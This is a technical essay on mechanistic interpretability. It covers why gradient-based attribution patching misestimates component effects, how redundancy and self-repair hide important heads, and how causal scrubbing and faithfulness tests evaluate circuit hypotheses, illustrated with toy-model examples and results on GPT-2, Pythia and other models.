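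### Where the curvature comes from

AtP*'s attention repair handles only the softmax immediately after a patched query or key. A head's output can also change the queries and keys of later heads, pass through later MLP blocks and alter the normalisation of the residual stream. AtP* still approximates these effects linearly.

Non-linear steps other than normalisation probably cause most of the error in attribution patching, although normalisation had seemed a likely source and Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared GPT-2 small with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation and with an ordinary fine-tuned version. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the model without normalisation.

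Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component. For attention heads this is almost true by definition, because they patch a head's output after it has applied its attention weights, so every remaining non-linear step comes later in the model.

MLP neurons are a better test because each has its own activation function $f$, which turns an input $z$ into the neuron's activation. A local correction would use $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$ and barely correlated with it (correlation 0.04). The local correction gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

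However, the formula leaves something out. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} \;=\; \frac{\partial M}{\partial f}\,f''(z) \;+\; \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial f^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

so even the local part of the curvature depends on $\partial M/\partial f$, the influence of the neuron's output on $M$. Without that factor, $f''(z)$ would be a poor predictor whichever part of the network caused the error.

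Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function contributes substantially to the error in neuron scores. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neurons scored before the activation function and 4.3% for neurons scored after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. An exact patch has the same effect in either place, since patching in the other prompt's $z$ also produces the other prompt's $f(z)$. The simplest way to improve gradient scores for neurons is therefore to compute them after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do for this reason.

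### A score for unreliable estimates

The expansion also suggests a warning sign. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R \;=\; \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)^{\top}\delta|}$$

They call this the reliability score, although a high value means the estimate is unreliable. It is 0.5 for the $a^2$ example and about 6 for the logistic one. At 1 or above, the second-order term is large enough to cancel the estimate or reverse its sign. This kind of sign error may explain the mismatch Wulff and Cangelosi found for reversed directions in π0.5.

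The score can be computed from a Hessian-vector product, without the whole Hessian. One backward pass gives the gradient. Taking its dot product with $\delta$ and differentiating again gives $H\delta$, and a second dot product with $\delta$ gives the required $\delta^\top H\delta$. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching.

The same number supplies a correction, which is to add $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate. For long moves, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each:

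$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\nabla M(a_{k-1})^{\top}\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\Big],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

If the Hessian changes smoothly along the path, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. In the logistic example, five steps give −0.991, close to the true −0.995. Two steps give −1.56 because one of them starts at the steepest point and applies that slope across the whole step.

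Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on three tasks: IOI, completing facts, and "greater-than", in which the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The errors below are averages over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true scores.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
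|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for IOI in most models, but in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error because the patch moved the activations too far. Five steps were only slightly better than plain attribution patching.

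Zhang and Wang also report that one step cuts the error for attention heads by 72 to 90%. That figure is based on median errors across all heads, which were already small. In Pythia-410M, for example, the median fell from 4.1% to 1.1%. The gains are usually smaller for the five most important heads, which matter most to anyone reading the top of a ranking.

#### Head 4.11

In a test on 50 IOI prompts, such an error moved one head in GPT-2 small, head 4.11, from 7th to 27th among the model's 144 heads. Its score was 0.765 under exact patching and 0.174 under attribution patching. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by attribution patching, the number in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, would have left it out.

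The reliability score for this head was 1.32, so it would have been flagged. The one-step correction raised its attribution score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th, so the corrected top 20 contained all 20 of the right heads instead of 19. But the corrected score was still only about half the true value, and a top ten would still have missed the head.

Over the whole list, the correction barely changed Kendall's tau between the estimated and exact rankings, which went from 0.568 to 0.567. On the greater-than task, five steps raised the overlap of the top five from 70% to 83%, but the top 20 still included only 54% of the right heads.

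#### How far to trust the warning

In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used the score to look for estimates that were wrong by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of them, but only 36% of the flagged components really had errors that large. Out of 1,000 components, that would mean flagging about 400, about 256 of them wrongly, and missing about 18 bad estimates. The score did much better when they left out the quarter of components with the smallest effects or the smallest changes in activation.

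The share of components the threshold flags also varies between samples. It was 40% in this test but only 7% in another test of the same model. Correcting that 7% lowered the median error by 10%, far less than correcting every component. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation.

Gradient scores for factual recall remain inaccurate at any threshold. For Gemma 2 2B, averaging each head's slope over ten points left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. Both methods must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, so either these curves need many more points or something other than curvature causes the error, such as a difference in how the estimated and exact scores were computed. Until the cause is known, a gradient ranking of heads for factual recall needs to be checked with exact patching.

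Zhang and Wang describe getting the corrections for all components from one Hessian-vector product. But each component's share of that product includes its interactions with every other component that moves, and these interactions don't occur when the component is patched alone. Removing them requires a separate product for each component, which may take more compute than patching the component.

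### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Guided-AP starts from exact patches instead of derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. Given 256 exact patches for an MLP layer, they use 64 on neurons sampled from all parts of the ranking and take the median error. They add this median to every unchecked estimate and use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

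They also timed the alternatives on Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. These are the results for IOI, with the error as a share of the total size of the true effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates only | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
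| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In a separate timing on attention heads, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Part of the difference arises because the patches ran in batches and the products ran one at a time, but the timings are still a strong reason to patch components with doubtful scores directly wherever the model is small enough.

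The sample has to be representative. Shifting the other neurons' estimates by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates nearly doubled the error on IOI compared with making no shift.

More accurate scores don't always produce a better ranking. Adding the same number to every unchecked estimate preserves the order of their signed scores, though it can move them relative to the neurons with exact scores or change their order by absolute size. Even without this shift, the method found almost all of the true top ten.

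Guided-AP can also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts, which could change how the components rank. On factual completion, this cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% in two Qwen models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because it learned mostly from exact patches on prompts where the component had a large estimate. It didn't clearly improve identification of the top ten components in either case.

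### Fixes with other aims

Some methods change the gradient for a purpose other than predicting the effect of one patch at a time. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, alters the backward pass through the softmax. When one attention weight falls, the others rise and may compensate, so an ordinary gradient understates the importance of each. GIM removes this compensation from the gradient because it is designed to find connections that form a faithful circuit.

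Zhang and Wang tested GIM against isolated patches of heads. On the five most important heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. But in a smaller test over all heads in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. AtP* lowered it to 2.9% and the one-step correction to 1.0%. A method can therefore improve the typical score while making scores for the most important heads worse.

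Zhang and Wang say that both RelP and EAP-GP, which targets saturation in circuit searches, produce more faithful circuits. They leave RelP out of their main comparison because it scores parts of the model at a different level of detail. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) need no corrupted prompt in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They carry the direction for the chosen output token backwards through a simplified, linear version of the model. They test the resulting scores for input words by blanking out the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of the right answer falls.

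A gradient method can be useful for finding circuits even if its scores agree poorly with the effects of single patches. An investigator who wants to know what a single patch would do should therefore judge the method by that agreement, not by its results on circuits.

### When the code computes the wrong gradient

A low correlation with exact patching can also come from a bug. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital summaries. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. Saha Roy used gradients to estimate the effect of mean-ablating each of the 1,600 heads, then checked the estimates against exact ablations of every head at ten decisions in one summary.

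The code mistakenly detached the activations at every layer, which made the software treat them as constants and stop tracing gradients through them. This cut every route through later attention layers, so each head's score covered only its direct effect.

| | With the bug | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with exact ablation | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Effect captured by the top 20, as a share of the exact top 20's | 48% | 92% |

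After the repair, 16 of the estimated top 20 heads were correct, but the Spearman correlation over all 1,600 heads was still only 0.51. Integrated gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the repaired code, lower than the simpler estimate. Saha Roy suspects this was because moving every layer at once took the model into unfamiliar states.

The bug also changed the larger study's rankings. For the choice of later characters in a code, the old and new rankings on the same 50 summaries shared 30 of their top 40 heads and five of their top eight. Two heads in the middle layers entered the top eight because much of their effect passes through later layers, and the faulty code couldn't trace that part. Saha Roy had tested every reported set of heads by exact intervention, so the paper's measured effects didn't depend on the faulty estimates.

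Attribution patching is known to be inaccurate, so the correlation of 0.36 did not look like a sign of a bug. Saha Roy found the bug only when another analysis returned zeros where there should have been effects.

A more direct test is to make the patch smaller, for example by moving the activation only 1% of the way. The curvature then has almost no effect, so a correct gradient should closely match the measured change. If it doesn't, the gradient is probably wrong. In the logistic example, the estimate for the 1% patch is −0.00030 and the true change is −0.00031, although the estimate for the full patch is off by a factor of more than 30. The test needs high numerical precision, because even identical runs can differ slightly. On Saha Roy's hardware, the measure of the model's preference had a standard deviation of 0.046 across identical runs, which is enough to hide the effect of a very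 small patch.

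## What happens when several components can do the same job?

Exact patching avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but it can still give an important component a score of zero. In the toy model, where $M = 3\cdot\min(a+b,\,1) + c + d$, components A and B each score 0 under noising. Corrupting both at once lowers $M$ from 6 to 3, and this drop is three quarters of the total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. A researcher who noised one component at a time would rank D first and conclude that A and B do nothing.

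### OR and AND relations

A and B have an OR relation, because either one is enough to supply the 3 points. If that part of the model were $3\cdot\min(a,b)$ instead, the output would need both, which is an AND relation. With activations of 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, exact patches change $M$ by these amounts:

| | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, noising | 0 | 0 | 3 |
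| OR, denoising | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AND, noising | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AND, denoising | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Noising finds neither component in an OR relation, because the one left clean is enough to maintain the output, while denoising finds both. In an AND relation, noising finds both components and denoising finds neither. In a transformer, two heads that copy the same name to the output may form an OR relation, and two earlier heads form an AND relation when a later head needs information from both.

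Patching in both directions finds every component in a simple OR or AND relation, but it can miss components when the two relations are combined. Suppose a model gets the answer right if A and B both work, or if C works. Noising A changes nothing because C is intact, and denoising A changes nothing because B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, so A and B both score 0 in both directions, even though together they can produce the answer without C.

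### Self-repair in trained models

Trained language models contain this kind of redundancy, and some of it only becomes active after damage. The best-known example is the eight Backup Name Mover Heads of the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues found in 2022. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three main Name Movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

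To check whether the backups were responsible, the researchers removed the main heads again but kept the backups' outputs at their intact-model values. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This was only about half the rise in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because other components compensated in turn.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that one layer can compensate for the loss of another, and named this the Hydra effect. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, a later attention layer increased its contribution and restored about 70% of what was lost. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would be an obvious cause of such redundancy.

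Some self-repair comes from reduced suppression rather than from a backup component. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed the Name Movers and calculated how much of the repair each later head accounted for. The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the Name Movers already predict, so they copy it more strongly once the Name Movers are gone. The negative heads normally attend more to such a name and lower its logit, so without the Name Movers they suppress it less. A head can therefore get a low ablation score partly because removing it weakens the negative heads' suppression, even if no other head could do its job.

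The final normalisation step can also help compensate for a removed component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) resample-ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and compared each head's direct effect with the actual change in the logits. If nothing compensated, the two would match. For many heads, especially in later layers, the logits changed less than the direct effect implied. This happened even in the last layer, which no attention or MLP block follows. Removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and magnifies what remains. Most of these repairs were incomplete and left a small but noticeable effect.

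However, normalisation can't explain most of the IOI backups' increase in importance. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* kept the normalisation scale at its original value, the backups retained about 80% of that increase.

Self-repair makes the methods disagree in a predictable way. Direct logit attribution measures what the main Name Movers write to the logits, while ablation measures how much the output changes after the rest of the model compensates for their removal. The Name Movers can therefore rank high under direct logit attribution and lower under ablation, and both rankings can be correct.

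### Removing components together

One way to find such components is to ablate them jointly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable for a model of this size, but it has 487,344 triples and about $2\times10^{43}$ possible subsets. Testing pairs would reveal A and B in the toy model. It would miss three heads that can each do the same job, because removing any two leaves the third to do it.

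A backup that is inactive in the intact model is harder to find than A or B. Suppose head P writes the answer, and head Q writes it only when P does not. Noising Q does nothing because its output is already zero. Denoising Q does nothing either, because its clean activation is zero, so denoising misses Q even though it finds the parts of an OR relation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never matters, in which case no score based only on those three numbers can distinguish the two.

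CoAx, the method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, compares each head's ablation effect before and after removing a set of heads that the researcher already considers important. It ranks the heads by how much this effect grows. For the 141 heads other than the main Name Movers, this takes 284 runs per prompt.

In the paper's test, CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model, a version of AtP*, did so 67% of the time. CoAx was less accurate at the top of its list, where its average precision was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for AtP* and about 0.06 for a random order.

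The researchers also removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The rate then fell to 40%, so the method's results depend on which heads are missing as well as on how much damage their removal does.

CoAx depends on choosing the right starting set, and the evidence for it is weaker outside the IOI backups. In 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, its ranking correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. An auditor could use CoAx to look for backups to a suspected cause, but a low score wouldn't rule out a head as a backup.

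### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the need to choose a starting set. They apply the Shapley–Shubik averaging over orders to components, which the researcher restores one at a time from their corrupted values. A component's Shapley value is the average change in $M$ at its turn:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and $v(S)$ is the output measure when the components in $S$ have their clean values and the others have their corrupted ones. The fraction is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

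In the toy model, restoring A adds 3 if B is still corrupted and nothing if B is already clean. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A and B each get 1.5. C gets 0 because its value never changes, and D gets 1. The four scores add up to 4, the full difference in output between the two inputs. They equal the integrated gradients scores for this model, but the two methods can differ on other models.

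Shapley values assign credit to A and B where noising assigned none, but they don't show whether either component is enough alone or both are needed. If both were needed (an AND relation), restoring A would add nothing before B is restored and 3 points afterward, which again averages 1.5. An engineer who sees 1.5 for each component can't tell whether corrupting A alone would lower the score by 3 points or not at all.

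Anyone who needs to know that has to measure the interaction separately. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten heads of the IOI circuit, using mean ablation. Pairs of heads with the same role were mostly redundant, but the strongest redundancy was between heads 5.5 and 3.0, which have different roles. Head 5.5 is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, while head 3.0 detects repeated tokens. A search for backups only among heads with the same role would have missed this pair.

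Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, and the whole experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU. Each additional head doubles the number of subsets, so 20 heads would take about 15 days at the same rate. For larger sets, researchers can average over a random sample of orders, which adds sampling noise. Scoring every head in GPT-2 small this way takes about 144 runs per order.

Some Shapley-based methods add assumptions that can fail when components are redundant. *MinShap* (2026) assumes that if restoring a component has no effect when a given set of components is active, restoring it will still have no effect when more components are added to that set. An AND relation violates this assumption, since restoring A alone does nothing, but restoring A when B is active adds 3. *MinShap* warns that the assumption may fail when components are strongly redundant or when the model reorganises after an ablation.

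Even exact Shapley values depend on many unrealistic combinations of activations, because most subsets mix clean and corrupted values.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

So far, the problem has been how to divide credit between redundant components. A researcher looking for a circuit has to choose between them, and the choice may be arbitrary, as it is between A and B in the toy model.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried removing every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

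When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations, each pairing a circuit with a reading of it, rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues didn't require a circuit to be minimal, so a working circuit with a harmless extra connection could count as another circuit. But they also found that preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out. They note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only needs to predict or control the network. It matters more to an auditor who claims to have found the cause of a fault.

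Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They searched for a set of connections that could perform the IOI task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name over the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

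Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and just three of them gave 86.7%. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output.

That chain shows how a circuit can get the right answer differently from the full model. Head 10.7 normally makes the right name less likely. In the three-connection circuit, the parts of the head that determine where it attends receive no input, so it probably spreads its attention over the whole prompt. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so a head that suppresses the names it attends to would suppress "John" more. If this explanation is right, the circuit is a shortcut that works because the wrong name is repeated.

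The three connections also show redundancy in the full model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Scoring connections one at a time by accuracy would therefore rank all three near the bottom. The difference between removing one and removing two is puzzling because breaking a chain in one place should normally do as much harm as breaking it in two.

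Chen and colleagues argue that no connection is indispensable, since they also found accurate circuits that avoided all three. But they found these circuits only when they searched separately on prompts where the right name always came first and prompts where it came second. Within either set, a circuit could succeed by always choosing the name in the same position. When the two sets were mixed, circuits that avoided the three connections averaged only 52% accuracy. There is strong evidence that many different circuits can do the task, but weaker evidence that they can do it without some connections in common.

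### When alternatives come from a threshold

Several groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer, even without an OR relation. The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs, using three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

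Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone (who the main character is). In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) to the final one ("Scar"). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

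Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group showed that changing the preferred answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Reporting only one of these subsets as the cause would have left out an equally effective alternative.

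However, the neurons' individual effects mostly added up. Their sum, scaled down slightly, explained 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets in a typical case, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted strongly. In the toy model, A and B each score zero alone, whereas here several neurons each push the output a little, and the answer changes once the total passes a threshold. If the total is more than twice what the change requires, the group can often be split into two parts that are each enough to change the answer.

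This also fits Yavuz's finding that separate subsets worked more often when the model was less confident. They worked in 13 of 15 cases when the logit difference between the two answers was below 4, and in 4 of 13 when it was higher. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after seeing some of the results. An auditor can reduce this kind of ambiguity by reporting each neuron's effect on the logit difference as well as whether the answer changed.

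### One mechanism or several?

Two different circuits could be samples of the same mechanism, or the model could contain two mechanisms. Chen and colleagues favour the second view, arguing that the alternatives are already active in normal operation, unlike backups, which respond to damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about a copying task. Niu is an author of both papers.

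Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models a sequence of words, repeated its beginning and tested whether each model continued it with the right word. They built separate sets of prompts from rarer and more common words and found 75 circuits in total. In the largest model, circuits for different word frequencies overlapped almost as much as circuits from two samples of the same frequency, with mean Jaccard indices of 0.37 and 0.39. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

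They then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections found for only one word frequency improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81 to 97% as much as on that one. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets of circuits recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping the model's internal state between prompts with rare and common words also worked almost as well as swapping between prompts with words of the same frequency. The circuits therefore behaved as if they carried out the same computation, even though their connections differed.

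To check that their test did not always find a single mechanism, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules. The models had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and use a memorised table when given another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

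Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found more variation within ordinary tasks. They changed features such as the grammar of the prompt, the number of items or the subject matter, then tested whether a circuit found on one version still worked on another. Across 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

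The seven failures are the strongest sign of separate mechanisms. The one-way transfers are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from a single task, in which the model has to remember which object is in which box.

These results are compatible with those of Makou and colleagues, because changing only how common the words are leaves the required computation the same, while changing the grammar or the number of items may not. All nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs for a similar copying task transferred in both directions. Overlap also predicted transfer poorly in their study, where the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

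A single circuit can also contain two different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits found for each task separately. Yet the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the separate box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for all the prompts in an audit.

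Transfer tests can't fully settle the dispute over the IOI circuits, because those circuits already work on the same prompts. Makou and colleagues say their own results also don't show whether a model has several independent routes, and that finding out would require ablating several circuits. Chen and colleagues report part of this test. When they removed the first of their two IOI circuits from GPT-2 small, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained, but accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The second circuit therefore couldn't serve as an independent route, either because it needed some of the 96 connections it shared with the first or because the rest of the damaged model interfered with it.

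## Can a test of the whole circuit say which ranking is right?

To find out which of two rankings is right, researchers can turn each one into a claim about the whole model, such as "only these ten heads matter", and test that claim. Comparing the rankings with each other can't answer the question.

### Testing a hypothesis by causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a general procedure for such tests. The researcher first writes a hypothesis, which is a simplified diagram of the computation with each part matched to a part of the model. Suppose a model takes three numbers and decides whether at least one of the first two exceeds 3. The hypothesis might be that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two checks, and nothing else matters.

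If that is right, many replacements should be harmless. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can take the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. A component outside the hypothesis can take its activation from any input at all. Causal scrubbing combines as many of these replacements as possible in a single run:

1. Draw a random input and start from the model's output.
2. For each component in the hypothesis that feeds into the current one, draw another random input on which the hypothesised feature has the same value.
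3. For everything else that feeds in, use activations from an unrelated random input.
4. Work backwards in this way until the input layer, then compute the output from the mixture.
5. Average over many runs and compare the result with the unmodified model.

Redwood Research reports the result as a percentage, where 100% is the model's ordinary loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the right answers.

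One test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers proposed that three heads pass the important information to the output. The hypothesis scored 88% when they added an account of how two of these heads get their information, 84% when they added an account of the third head instead, and 72% when they included both. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements (up to 51 different inputs in one run here), so it has more ways to fail, whereas the hypothesis that the whole model computes its own output would always score 100%. The lower score therefore doesn't make the detailed hypothesis worse than the vaguer ones.

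The method also helped improve a hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer model. The simple account, in which the head matches a single earlier token, recovered only 35% of the performance. Letting the head compare three consecutive tokens and making a few other changes raised this to 86%.

### Scrubbing the toy model

Causal scrubbing scores whole hypotheses, so a researcher can use it to rank components only by comparing several hypotheses that each leave out a different component but are otherwise equally detailed.

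In the toy model, $M = 3\cdot\min(a+b,\,1) + c + d$ is 6 on the clean input and 2 on the corrupted one, and the behaviour to explain is this gap of 4. Suppose the dataset contains the two inputs equally often. To test the hypothesis that B does not matter, we give B its clean or corrupted value at random. On the clean input, $M$ stays at 6 because A alone keeps $a+b$ at 1 or more. On the corrupted input, $M$ is 2 when B gets its corrupted value and 5 when it gets its clean value, an average of 3.5, so the gap falls to 2.5.

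| Left out of the hypothesis | Average $M$, clean | Average $M$, corrupted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A and B, resampled together | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

So the test rejects the hypothesis that B does not matter, even though B scored zero under noising. The hypothesis that C does not matter passes in full, even though C ranked first under zero ablation. Ranked by how much of the gap disappears, A and B tie for first (1.5 each), followed by D (1) and C (0).

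Scrubbing one component like this is resample ablation measured on both inputs. The clean input contributes half the noising score and the corrupted input half the denoising score, so the lost gap is the average of the two scores. For B, that is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. This average is a reasonable compromise between the two rankings, but it doesn't show that either ranking is wrong for the effect it measures.

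The order also depends on how often each input occurs in the dataset, because this changes the mix of replacement values even though the model stays the same. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs are clean, leaving out B reduces the gap by $3p$, while leaving out D always reduces it by 1. D therefore ranks above A and B whenever fewer than a third of the inputs are clean.

### What a passing score can hide

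Redwood Research compares average performance before and after scrubbing, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Leaving out D would lower the clean output by 0.5 and raise the corrupted one by 0.5. If the behaviour to explain were the average of $M$ over both inputs, it would stay at 4, and D would appear irrelevant.

A 2023 follow-up post, *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, gives a similar example with a model that adds up a list of numbers but always answers 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. A false hypothesis leaves out this number, so the test replaces it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases the error falls to 0, and in another quarter it rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

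Such cancellation is more likely when the model already performs badly, because replacements have more room to improve its answers. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual examples. In the comments, a Redwood researcher suggests choosing the allowed replacements that do the most damage rather than drawing them at random.

An incomplete hypothesis can also pass because it leaves out components that oppose the right answer. Redwood Research gives the Negative Name Movers as an example. When copying the name is correct, these heads only hurt performance, so scrubbing them improves it. That gain can hide the loss from leaving out a useful head.

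Finally, the test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, and it doesn't check how a component computes its result. For example, a model might decide which of two positive numbers is larger by comparing their reciprocals. The hypothesis that it compares the numbers directly would still pass, unless the researcher split the comparison into smaller steps.

In practice, low scores have been a bigger obstacle than false passes. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was the negative result that existing explanations were less faithful than people thought, and that the team abandoned interpretability research a few months afterwards. He called their results on IOI mediocre. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

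### Keeping the top components, or removing them

Faithfulness is a simpler test and needs no account of what each component computes. A ranking provides a series of circuits: the top component, the top two, and so on. Let $M_k$ be the output measure when the top $k$ components stay intact and all the others take their corrupted values. The usual normalised score is

$$\text{faithfulness}(k) = \frac{M_k - M_0}{M_{\text{full}} - M_0}$$

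A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's result. The opposite test patches the top $k$ components and leaves the rest intact, then measures how much of $M_{\text{full}} - M_0$ disappears.

These two tests can rank circuits differently. In the toy model, keeping A and D gives a faithfulness of 1, while keeping A and B gives 0.75. But removing A and D causes a drop of only 0.25, because B takes over from A, while removing A and B causes a drop of 0.75. A and D are therefore the better choice for someone who wants the smallest working circuit, and A and B for someone who wants to disable the behaviour with two patches.

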